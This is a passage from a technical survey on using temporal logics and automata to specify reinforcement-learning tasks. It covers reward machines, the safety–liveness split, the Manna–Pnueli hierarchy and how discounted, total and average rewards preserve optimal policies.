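Suppose the switch turns a lamp on and off, the lamp is off at the start, and the labels include a proposition l for "the lamp is on". Then the number of presses is even exactly when the lamp is off at the last step, which LTLf can express as G F ¬l. Every regular task can be expressed in the same way if the labels record the state of a suitable automaton, because a formula then only has to check that the last state is accepting.

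The counting still has to be done somewhere. A labelling function sees one transition at a time, so it can report the lamp only if the environment's state includes it. Otherwise, the two-state automaton has to run alongside the environment to produce the label. Whether LTLf can express a task therefore depends on the labels, much as what a Markov reward can express depends on the choice of state.

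De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi deliberately use this division of labour in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, the reward depends only on what happens at even time points. They add a clock that passes on only those steps, so the task specification doesn't need to track parity. They also prove that an LTLf clock and an LTLf task can always be merged into a single LTLf formula. A clock that ticks at every second step, regardless of the labels, must therefore be specified in LDLf or by an automaton.

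### From yes or no to numbers

An automaton only accepts or rejects a trace, while a reward machine can assign different numbers to different kinds of trace. Both use a finite set of states as memory. A reward machine can produce a reward that depends on the trace so far if and only if the reward takes finitely many values and, for each value, the traces that receive it form a regular language. Any reward machine can be converted into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces whose last step receives a chosen value. Conversely, running the automata for all the values in parallel gives a reward machine that outputs the value whose automaton accepts.

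Toro Icarte and colleagues state the same limit in terms of regular expressions over transitions. For example, they note that a reward machine cannot track how many times the agent has reached a state. That takes additional memory, such as the stack in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Formulas can produce the same rewards if each is paired with a number. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses a list of pairs (φ, r). At each step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers r whose formulas φ are true of the history so far. A list containing only the coffee formula paired with 1 gives exactly the rewards of the robot's reward machine.

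De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, show that such lists of LDLf formulas and reward machines can express the same rewards. To turn a list into a machine, one builds an automaton for each formula, runs the automata side by side and adds up the rewards of the formulas that are true. To turn a machine into a list, one first adds states, if necessary, so that the machine's reward depends only on the state it has just entered. Each state u then has a regular expression ρᵤ for the traces that lead to it, and the formula ⟨ρᵤ⟩ end receives that state's reward. Exactly one of these formulas is true at any time, so the sum always equals the machine's reward.

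If the list contains only LTLf formulas, the traces that earn each reward value must form a star-free set. No such list can reproduce the two-state machine for the switch.

A single formula can also have several rewards attached to it. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues classify a formula by whether it is true or false of the history so far and whether that could still change. In u₀ and u₁, the coffee formula is false but could become true. In u₂ it is true but could become false, and in u₃ it is permanently false. A designer could assign rewards of −1, 1 and −10 to these three situations, respectively. This takes no more states than the formula's automaton.

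All of these schemes give rewards at every step. To evaluate only the complete trace, Brafman and colleagues add an action that ends the run, and they give a formula's reward only if the formula is true at that point.

### Does modular counting matter in practice?

Published tasks seem to need it rarely. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues write several standard reinforcement-learning problems as formulas:

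- Mountain Car, where a car must get up a hill: F goal
- Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright: G ¬failure
- Cliff Walking, where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff: ¬cliff U goal
- Taxi, where a driver must pick up a passenger and then drop them off: F(pickup ∧ F dropoff)

None of them involves a counter. A more recent example is a game in *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), where the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door, and never touch lava. The method can handle any regular language, but the experiments mostly use automata and LTLf. This is limited evidence, since people demonstrating a logic tend to choose tasks that suit it.

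Brafman and colleagues give an example that favours LDLf but does not need counting. A robot must have permission before it enters a restricted area, with a new permission for each entry. They remark that the LTLf version of their formula is not immediate. The automaton only has to store whether there is an unused permission. A permission always sets this value to "yes" and an entry sets it to "no", so no block of labels can swap the two, and the rule is star-free. If a permission and an entry never fall on the same step, let W stand for G ¬enter ∨ (¬enter U permit), meaning "no entry before the next permission". The rule is then W ∧ G(enter → N W).

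## Infinite-trace tasks: safety, liveness and omega-regular languages

Some tasks have no last step. A patrol robot must keep returning to the office, and a service robot must respond to every request, however late it comes. If r means "somebody requests a visit", these tasks are

G F o and G(r → F o).

No finite trace can show whether the robot has accomplished either task. Whatever it did in its first thousand steps, it may still visit the office infinitely often or never again. If we interpret G F o on finite traces, it requires only that o hold at the last step, so these tasks need infinite traces. Infinite traces can also represent tasks that end, since *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns a run that ends into an infinite one by repeating its final state forever.

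### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms informally in 1977. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define them as follows, where a property P is any set of infinite traces and a prefix is a finite initial part of a trace:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
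- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that is in P.

"Never knock over the decoration", G ¬d, is a safety property, because any trace that violates it does so at a definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy it. F o, G F o and G(r → F o) are liveness properties, because whatever the robot has done so far, it can still satisfy them by visiting the office repeatedly from then on. The coffee task, F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d, is not a liveness property, because the robot can't satisfy it after knocking over the decoration. It isn't a safety property either, because a robot that leaves the decoration alone but never fetches coffee violates it, even though at every step it could still complete the task.

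Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Visit the office within five steps of every request" requires the robot to act, but it is a safety property because a violation is certain once five steps have passed after a request without a visit.

### Splitting a property in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) constructs the two parts directly. A finite trace is called dead if none of its continuations is in P.

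- S contains the infinite traces that have no dead prefix.
- L contains the traces in P and all traces that have a dead prefix.

S is a safety property because any trace outside S has a dead prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If the finite trace is dead, all its continuations are in L, and otherwise it has a continuation in P, which is a subset of L. A trace in both S and L has no dead prefix, so it can be in L only if it is in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both S and L.

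For example, take p U q. A finite trace is dead if it contains a step with neither p nor q before the first q. The traces without a dead prefix are those that satisfy

G p ∨ (p U q),

which reads "p holds unless q": p lasts until q occurs, or forever if q never occurs. The permission rule for the restricted area has the same shape. L excludes only the traces on which p always holds and q never does, so its formula is F(q ∨ ¬p). The usual choice for the liveness part is the simpler F q. Either one gives p U q when combined with "p holds unless q", so the split is not unique.

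The safety part of (¬o) U c, from the stricter coffee task, is that the robot doesn't visit the office before its first coffee. The liveness part, F c, is that it eventually gets coffee. A robot that goes back and forth between the hall and the alcove forever satisfies the safety part but not the liveness part.

Designers who specify only the safety part get solutions of this kind. In Manna and Pnueli's example, the rule is that two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time. A system can satisfy this rule by never letting either program use the resource. Designers can easily omit the liveness part because each safety rule looks complete on its own.

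The theorem does not mean that liveness properties are free of hard constraints when combined. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. For instance, G ¬d is equivalent to

F G ¬d ∧ (G ¬d ∨ F G d).

Each half is a liveness property, since any finite trace can be extended to satisfy the first half by never having d again, or the second by having d at every later step. Together, the two halves require that d never occurs.

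### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

Liveness covers tasks as different as visiting the office once and visiting it infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli classify properties more finely, by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must meet a given condition on finite traces.

| Class | Prefixes that meet the condition | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | never knock over the decoration: G ¬d |
| Guarantee | at least one | get coffee, then reach the office: F(c ∧ X F o) |
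| Recurrence | infinitely many | keep returning to the office: G F o |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | eventually stop knocking over the decoration: F G ¬d |

Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives a larger class, the obligation properties. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity properties. Every LTL formula defines a reactivity property.

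An instruction like "respond to requests" can belong to several classes, depending on what the designer means:

- r → F o concerns only a request on the first step. It is a guarantee.
- F r → F(r ∧ F o) means that if there are any requests, a visit must follow at least one of them. It is an obligation.
- G(r → F o) requires a visit after every request. It is a recurrence property, because it holds exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which no request is still open.
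- G F r → G F o means that if requests keep coming forever, so must the visits. It is a reactivity property.

The last two formulas differ only if the requests stop. If there are three requests in all and the robot ignores them, it violates G(r → F o) but satisfies G F r → G F o. The robot can't plan to take advantage of this, because it never learns that no more requests will come.

Safety and guarantee properties are also recurrence properties. For example, "no d so far" is true of infinitely many prefixes exactly when it is true of all of them, and "o has occurred" is true of infinitely many prefixes exactly when it is true of at least one. Safety and guarantee properties are persistence properties too, and the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence. Negation turns safety into guarantee and recurrence into persistence, and vice versa. The software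 library Spot can determine a formula's class.

### What a monitor can confirm or refute

A monitor reads a trace step by step and gives a verdict once the outcome is certain. It can refute a property when no continuation satisfies it, and confirm a property when every continuation does. The definitions above therefore determine what it can do:

- If a trace violates a safety property, the monitor refutes the property after finitely many steps.
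- If a trace satisfies a guarantee property, the monitor confirms the property after finitely many steps.
- A monitor can never refute a liveness property.
- A monitor can never confirm a property whose negation is a liveness property.

G F o and its negation, F G ¬o, are both liveness properties, so a monitor for the patrol task never gives a verdict. A monitor for G(r → F o) never gives one either, since the robot can still answer an open request and can always ignore a future one. For the coffee task, the monitor can refute but never confirm, because a robot that has delivered the coffee may still knock over the decoration. For (¬o) U c, the monitor confirms when the robot gets coffee and refutes when the robot first enters the office without it, but never gives a verdict if the robot does neither.

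A monitor reaches a verdict on every trace only if the property is both a safety property and a guarantee property. With finitely many possible labels, these are the properties that a monitor can always decide within a fixed number of steps, such as "visit the office within the first ten steps".

All this assumes that any sequence of labels is possible. A monitor that uses a model of the environment can sometimes decide earlier. If the door to the alcove locked permanently after the first delivery, the monitor could confirm at that moment that the coffee task is satisfied.

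### Automata without a last state

The run of an automaton on an infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states it visits infinitely often. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, and Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, use these conditions, among others:

- Büchi: some states are accepting, and the run visits at least one of them infinitely often.
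- Co-Büchi: some states are rejecting, and the run visits each of them only finitely often.
- Rabin: there is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of sets of states. For at least one pair, the run visits some state in Gᵢ infinitely often and every state in Bᵢ only finitely often.
- Parity: every state has a whole number, and the largest number that occurs infinitely often in the run is even.

A two-state Büchi automaton recognizes "infinitely often o". It moves to w₁, its accepting state, on every label that contains o and to w₀ on every other label. A robot that goes back and forth between the hall and the office produces the run w₁, w₀, w₁, w₀, …, which the automaton accepts. If the robot stops visiting the office, the run stays in w₀ from then on and the automaton rejects it.

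The same two states can express "eventually always o" (F G o) under a different acceptance condition. With the single Rabin pair B = {w₀} and G = {w₁}, the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy this formula. In a parity automaton, assigning 1 to w₀ and 2 to w₁ gives G F o, and changing w₁'s number to 0 gives F G o.

These automata are deterministic, so the current state and the label determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may allow several next states, and accepts a trace if at least one possible run satisfies the condition. The omega-regular languages are the sets of infinite traces that nondeterministic Büchi automata accept. Deterministic Rabin and parity automata accept the same class of languages.

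### What LTL leaves out

LTL defines only the star-free omega-regular languages, just as LTLf defines only the star-free regular languages. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) lists star-free omega-regular expressions and counter-free Büchi automata as equivalent to LTL, and *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025) adds first-order logic and deterministic counter-free automata with stronger acceptance conditions.

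The standard example of a property that LTL can't express is "p holds at every even step", with steps counted from 0 and no requirement on odd steps. Wolper (1983) proved this in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*. Let tᵢ be the trace on which p is true at every step except step i. The property is true of tᵢ when i is odd and false when i is even. But an LTL formula with n "next" operators (X) has the same truth value on every tᵢ with i > n, so it can't match the property on all these traces. For example, p ∧ X X p is false on t₀ and t₂ but true on t₁ and on every tᵢ from t₃ onwards.

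The proof is an induction like the one for the switch, with the distance to the missing p in place of the number of steps left. Each "next" moves the missing p one step closer, so n of them can't reach it if i > n.

One might try

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p),

but this makes p false at every odd step. It therefore rejects the trace on which p is always true, which has the property. Wolper points out that the formula works for an additional proposition q that acts as a clock: q is true at exactly the even steps, and G(q → p) then states the property. As with the lamp, counting is no problem if the labels already do it.

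The property that p holds at every even step can be written as (p; true)^ω, a regular expression with infinite repetition. It is a safety property, since any violation can be detected at the first even step without p. So LTL cannot express some properties even in the lowest class of the hierarchy, though a monitor could detect their violations as easily as those of any other safety property.

### Eventually always, and random environments

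No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy F G o. Suppose one did. On the trace with o at every step, its run must visit an accepting state after some number of steps. Insert one step without o at that point, and continue with o forever. The new trace still satisfies F G o, so the run must visit an accepting state again later. Insert another step without o there, and so on. Because the automaton is deterministic, each insertion leaves the earlier part of the run unchanged. In the limit, the trace violates F G o because it has infinitely many steps without o, but the automaton accepts it because the run visits accepting states infinitely often.

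In Manna and Pnueli's classification, deterministic Büchi automata accept exactly the omega-regular languages that are recurrence properties. F G o is a persistence property but not a recurrence property, so no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts it.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognize F G o with three states. It starts in n₀ and may stay there on any label, or move to the accepting state n₁ at any step. From n₁, any label without o leads to a rejecting state that it can't leave. If a trace satisfies F G o, a run that moves to n₁ late enough is accepting.

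This freedom causes a problem when the automaton runs alongside a random environment. In the product, the policy chooses among the automaton's possible next states at the same time as it chooses the robot's action, before the environment responds. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) notes that the product then may not reflect the true probability of satisfying the property.

For example, suppose a coin flip determines the second label. On the first label, an automaton must move to a state for "heads next" or "tails next", and it accepts if the second label matches. Every trace has an accepting run, so the property holds with probability 1. But a policy in the product has to choose a state before the coin lands, so it succeeds with probability ½. The product can therefore underestimate the probability, but it never overestimates it, because only traces that satisfy the property have accepting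 runs.

Deterministic automata avoid the problem but need a Rabin, parity or similar acceptance condition. Some nondeterministic automata avoid it too. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the term "good for MDPs" for them. An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the property. The three-state automaton for F G o qualifies because the policy can wait to move the automaton to n₁ until the robot has reached a part of the environment where it can keep o true forever.

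The usual choice is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is deterministic once it reaches an accepting state. According to *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), such automata can accept every omega-regular language. Limit-determinism alone is not enough, because the coin automaton also has it. The translation must also produce an automaton whose nondeterministic choices can be delayed. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) builds limit-deterministic automata state by state from LTL formulas that may include past operators, which add no expressive power. Turning the acceptance condition into rewards an agent can learn from is a separate problem.

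### Infinite tasks from finite formulas

Aminof and colleagues use the hierarchy itself as a language. Their logic LTLf+ puts one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula φ:

- ∀φ: every non-empty prefix of the infinite trace satisfies φ.
- ∃φ: at least one prefix satisfies φ.
- ∀∃φ: infinitely many prefixes satisfy φ.
- ∃∀φ: all but finitely many prefixes satisfy φ.

One can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The coffee task becomes ∃F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ ∀G ¬d. The patrol task becomes ∀∃G F o, which requires infinitely many prefixes to end at the office. The formula ∀∃F o would require only a single visit, because once the robot has been at the office, every longer prefix satisfies F o.

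PPLTL+ uses the same quantifiers with pure-past formulas, which contain only past operators and are evaluated at the last step of each prefix. In PPLTL+, the patrol task is simply ∀∃o.

Both logics define exactly the properties that LTL defines. By Manna and Pnueli's theorem, every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of formulas that require a past condition to hold infinitely often, which is what ∀∃ expresses in PPLTL+. LTLf and pure-past formulas define the same sets of finite traces, so the result carries over to LTLf+. If one uses LDLf instead, the logic reaches all omega-regular languages. For example, "p holds at every even step" becomes

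∀(⟨(p; true)*⟩ end ∨ ⟨(p; true)*; p⟩ end).

The formulas are attractive in practice because they translate into ordinary deterministic automata on finite traces. For example, the two-state automaton with w₀ and w₁ accepts a finite trace exactly when o is true at the last step. It expresses ∀∃ with a Büchi condition on w₁, and ∃∀ with a co-Büchi condition that rejects w₀. Expressing ∀ requires making the automaton stay forever in the first non-accepting state it enters after a step, and expressing ∃ requires the same for the first accepting state. Running the automata for all parts of a formula in parallel gives a deterministic automaton whose acceptance condition combines the conditions of the parts. This avoids determinizing a Büchi automaton, a step that has long hindered tools for LTL.

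For random environments, De Giacomo, Li and colleagues simplify the acceptance condition by allowing some nondeterminism. They turn each finite-trace automaton into a small limit-deterministic one and combine these into one Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. If the transition probabilities are known, standard methods can then find a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

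## How discounted, total and average rewards limit temporal objectives

A learning algorithm needs rewards, so a designer who has written a formula or built an automaton must turn it into rewards and choose how to combine them. The designer can discount the rewards, add them up (the total return), or take their long-run mean per step (the limit average). This choice determines which formulas have an optimality-preserving translation that works for all transition probabilities.

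### Discounting trades reliability for speed

Suppose a robot must eventually reach a dock. It gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing afterwards. On its first move it picks one of two routes:

- The short route takes it to the dock on the next step with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot breaks down for good.
- The long route has a slow lift. At each step the lift comes with probability q and takes the robot to the dock. If q is above 0, the robot is certain to arrive eventually.

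The long route is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the discounted value of the short route is 0.9γ, and that of the long route is γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

| Discount γ | Lift's chance per step q | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0.99, the robot chooses the less reliable route. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects the choice, but a slower lift makes it wrong again. The robot chooses the long route only if 1 − γ is smaller than q / (9(1 − q)), so for every discount factor below 1, a slow enough lift makes the robot choose wrongly.

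Changing the rewards doesn't help either. With a penalty of c for breaking down, the short route has value γ(0.9 − 0.1c). The long route's value approaches 0 as the lift gets slower, so the long route beats the short one for every working lift only if c is at least 9. But if the lift is out of order (q = 0), the short route is the only way to the dock, and it beats waiting forever only if c is less than 9.

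Alur and colleagues prove that no other choice of rewards does better. In their environment, one action leads to the goal and another to a waiting state. Suppose some rewards between 0 and 1 and some discount factor worked for all transition probabilities.

1. Let the goal action always succeed, and let the robot never leave the waiting state. Only the goal action satisfies "eventually reach the goal", so its return must be higher by some margin ε.
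2. Choose a step t so late that all rewards from then on are worth at most ε/2 together.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The robot leaves the waiting state for the goal with a chance so small that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The goal action fails with a tiny probability.
4. These changes are too small to close the gap, so the goal action still has the higher return. But waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, and the goal action does not.

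The proof relies only on distant rewards having little weight. It doesn't assume the reward machine has finitely many states, so the theorem covers every history-dependent reward, however much memory it requires. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety properties.

The theorem does not cover tasks with a fixed deadline. For "visit the office within ten steps", a reward machine can count the steps and give a reward of 1 on the tenth step if the robot has been to the office by then. The expected return is γ⁹ times the probability of success, so the same policies maximize both. If the machine gave the reward on arrival instead, discounting could favour a policy that tends to arrive earlier over one that is more likely to arrive in time.

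For tasks that never end, raising γ may not help even in a single environment. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies for a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that makes accepting transitions infinitely often. The first policy always makes an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a ½ probability of making one at every step of the run and a ½ probability of never making any. The first policy is better for this objective. But if each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy is worth about 9.6 at γ = 0.99 and the second is worth 50. As γ approaches 1, the second policy's value is still about 5 times the first's.

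### Total rewards and an extra final state

Without discounting, delay does not reduce the total reward. If the robot gets 1 on its first arrival at the dock, the total is 1 when it arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so the expected total equals the probability of arriving. This is 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the long route, however slow the lift. For "never knock over the decoration", a reward of −1 for the first accident works just as well.

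The coffee task combines the two. The reward machine gives 1 when it enters u₂ (coffee delivered) and −1 when it leaves u₂ because the robot has knocked over the decoration. The total is 1 on exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The same approach works for every omega-regular obligation property, because a suitable automaton switches between accepting and rejecting states only a bounded number of times. If the rewards record these switches, their total shows whether the automaton accepts the trace.

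No finite part of a run determines whether it satisfies the patrol task, G F o, which requires visiting the office infinitely often. If every visit earns a reward of 1, a policy that succeeds with probability ½ has an infinite expected total, just like one that always succeeds. If the agent instead earns +1 on entering the office and −1 on leaving, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for as long as it keeps patrolling, so a patrol that never ends has no limiting total.

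*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by turning the patrol task into one of reaching a single state:

1. Combine the environment with a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. For the patrol task, the accepting transitions are the visits to the office.
2. Add a final state t. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before.
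3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching t.

The agent can simulate the extra state by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition, so it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. After n accepting transitions, the chance of having reached t is 1 − ζⁿ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, but a run with finitely many may also reach it.

That luck can mislead the agent. Suppose the patrol robot must commit to one of two floors. On the way to the upper floor it breaks down with probability 0.1, but once there it can visit the office forever. The lower floor is safe to reach, but after each visit there the robot breaks down with probability j. The upper floor satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the lower one with probability 0. The upper floor also leads to t with probability 0.9. The lower floor leads there with probability

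(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − j)).

With ζ = 0.99 and j = 0.01, this value is 0.50, and the robot correctly chooses the upper floor. If j falls to 0.0001 and ζ stays the same, the value rises to 0.99, and the robot chooses the floor where it is sure to fail. Raising ζ to 0.9999 returns the value to 0.50.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) restate the guarantee precisely in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*. For every environment and automaton, there is a threshold ζ₀ < 1 such that, whenever ζ₀ ≤ ζ < 1, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. The threshold matters only when no policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, because otherwise every ζ works.

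The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Alur and colleagues note that in practice people pick a large default value and hope it is large enough. Shao similarly objects that it is unclear how to choose the key parameters of existing methods with optimality guarantees.

A large ζ also slows learning, because the agent rarely reaches t and so rarely gets a reward. Hahn and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition until the run reaches t. The expected total is the probability of reaching t divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Equivalently, one can leave out t and give rewards of 1, ζ, ζ² and so on for successive accepting transitions, so that the discount applies to accepting transitions instead of steps. With ζ = 0.99, the policy that is sure to make an accepting transition every ten steps earns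 100, so it correctly ranks above the one that succeeds with probability ½, which earns 50 on average.

### Average rewards

The limit average does not depend on any finite part of a run. For "eventually reach the dock", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 on each step until the robot arrives and 1 from then on. For a safety property, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The average is 1 if the trace satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value equals the probability of success, and the same machine works in every environment.

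The coffee robot's original machine, which gives a reward of 1 on every step that ends in u₂, also works with the limit average. A policy's value is then exactly its probability of satisfying the formula. Under discounting, the same rewards failed to reproduce the formula's ranking of policies.

Averaging helps a Markov reward much less. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is, or drive to the station and come back. Every successful run ends with the car staying put forever, so its average is the reward for staying put. A car that never goes to the station has the same average, so no Markov reward can give it a lower one, even if the designer knows the environment completely. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit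 and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 on each step after the first visit until there is a second.

### Infinitely often, seen through labels

Even a reward machine may not be enough for "infinitely often b". Rewarding each b fails for the same reason as before. Suppose one policy has a 0.9 probability of producing b on every second step and a 0.1 probability of never producing it. Its average reward is 0.45, while a policy that is certain to produce b once every hundred steps has an average of only 0.01.

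Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels gives the right optimal policies in every environment. For any such machine, they call a cycle of machine states "empty" if all its labels are empty and "full" if all its labels contain b.

1. Every full cycle must have a higher average reward than every empty one. Otherwise, in an environment where the agent chooses between repeating the two forever, the empty cycle would be optimal. There are finitely many cycles, so some smallest gap ε separates the two kinds.
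2. Somewhere in the machine there is an empty cycle with a state from which the machine can read a b and later return to the same state.
3. Go round this empty cycle m times, then take the detour through b, and repeat the whole pattern forever. The trace contains b infinitely often, but if m is large, its average is hardly higher than that of the empty cycle.
4. Now let the agent choose between this trace and an action that leads to a full cycle with a probability just below 1, and otherwise to a state where b never occurs again. The second option has the higher average but a lower probability of satisfying the formula.

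The machine could give full rewards if the last b was at most k steps ago, which would handle the example with visits every hundred steps. But k has to be fixed, and in some environments the robot will need more than k steps between visits.

### A reward machine that reads states and actions

Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation could succeed if it built a different machine for each set of states and actions. Le and colleagues proved that it can for every omega-regular objective. Their machines read the actual transitions (state, action and next state) and work for all transition probabilities, with no parameter to tune.

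The construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It starts with the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton for the objective. An end component is a part of the product in which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. An end component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the Rabin condition. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the objective eventually enters an accepting end component and stays there.

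Giving a reward of 1 on every step inside such a component does not ensure that the robot completes its task. On the coffee robot's floor plan, the hall, the coffee room and the office all lie in one accepting component for the patrol task. A robot could go back and forth between the hall and the coffee room, collect the full reward and never visit the office again.

Le and colleagues therefore use accepting components with exactly one permitted action in each state. An agent that keeps to these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often, with probability 1. The reward machine gives 1 on each step while the agent keeps to them, and 0 forever once it deviates. On the floor plan, the permitted actions are to enter the office from the hall and then to return. A robot that sometimes fetches coffee between visits to the office also satisfies the formula but gets an average reward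 of 0. An optimality-preserving translation is allowed to rule out such policies.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition that has occurred so far and computes the accepting components from this record. A new transition may change these components, so an agent that has deviated also gets another chance when one occurs. With probability 1, the record eventually contains every transition that keeps recurring, so only runs that satisfy the objective have a long-run average reward of 1. The machine has exponential size because it needs separate states for different sets of recorded transitions.

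The correctness proof shows that a policy's average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the objective. It also shows that if a policy satisfies the objective with probability p, some policy has an average reward of at least p. The best average reward therefore equals the best probability, and any policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability.

For a given environment, this machine switches between rewards of 0 and 1 only a bounded number of times. Rewarding the switches, as in the coffee task, would therefore make it work for total rewards too.

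All of this is consistent with the impossibility result for "infinitely often b", which concerns machines that read only labels. A robot waiting for a very slow lift to the office and a robot that has given up can produce the same long sequence of empty labels. Their states and actions differ, however, since only the first robot keeps choosing to wait. Le and colleagues' machine can therefore give the waiting robot a reward of 1 on every step, however long the lift takes.

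### Learning in a single uninterrupted run

Most of these methods assume that the agent can return to the start between attempts. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for absolute liveness properties. A non-empty property is an absolute liveness property if adding any finite prefix to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. In LTL, these properties are the satisfiable formulas φ equivalent to F φ.

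F o, G F o and F G o are absolute liveness properties. G(r → F o), "respond to every request", is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A trace in which r and o never occur satisfies it, but adding a request at the front makes it false.

Average-reward learning algorithms typically need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Even if the environment has this property, its product with an automaton may not. For F G a ∨ F G ¬a, for example, the automaton may enter states that check only one half of the formula and have no way back. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its start state and leaves the agent where it is. The rewards are 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset, and 0 otherwise. Finitely many resets don't affect whether the objective is satisfied, because an absolute liveness property doesn't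 depend on how the trace began.

The penalty must be large enough that a policy gains nothing by resetting forever. If a policy could reset only once every thousand steps and earn 1 on all the others, c would have to be below about −1,000. The penalty needed therefore depends on the unknown environment, as ζ₀ does.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this machine, even though the machine reads only labels, because the proof requires a state from which the agent can never recover. Here the agent can always try again, so the highest possible probability of success is either 0 or 1. A policy with the highest average reward can't get more frequent rewards by lowering its probability of success.

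The guarantee covers policies that are stationary and deterministic on the product. With unlimited memory, an agent could stay in a state labelled a for one step, then two, then three, and so on, leaving and resetting after each stay. The resets become so rare that the average reward approaches 1, the same as for staying forever, but the trace violates F G a.

### Can reward machines express infinite-trace tasks?

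Reward machines can express some tasks on infinite traces, but not most of them if the rewards are discounted. The table shows when a reward machine has the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities.

| Task | Discounted | Total | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the office within ten steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Eventually reach the dock, or never knock over the decoration | no | yes | yes |
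| Keep returning to the office | no | yes, if it reads states and actions | only if it reads states and actions |

Discounting can still be useful for the tasks with "no" entries. If the designer knows roughly how slow the environment can be, a discount factor close enough to 1 may well give the right policy for reaching the dock. Alur and colleagues also describe a method with two discount factors, one for accepting states and a higher one for all the others. It works for every LTL formula if the factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be again depends on the transition probabilities.

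### What an agent can learn

Even with a perfect translation, the agent doesn't know how long it must explore. An objective is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if an algorithm can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of steps the algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable.

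*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds, so even "eventually reach the dock" and "never knock over the decoration" are not PAC-learnable.

Their proof uses two environments with a start state, a goal and a dead end. In one of them, action a₁ leads to the goal with a small probability p, action a₂ leads to the dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the start state, it can only guess which action is right. The number of steps N must therefore be at least

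log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

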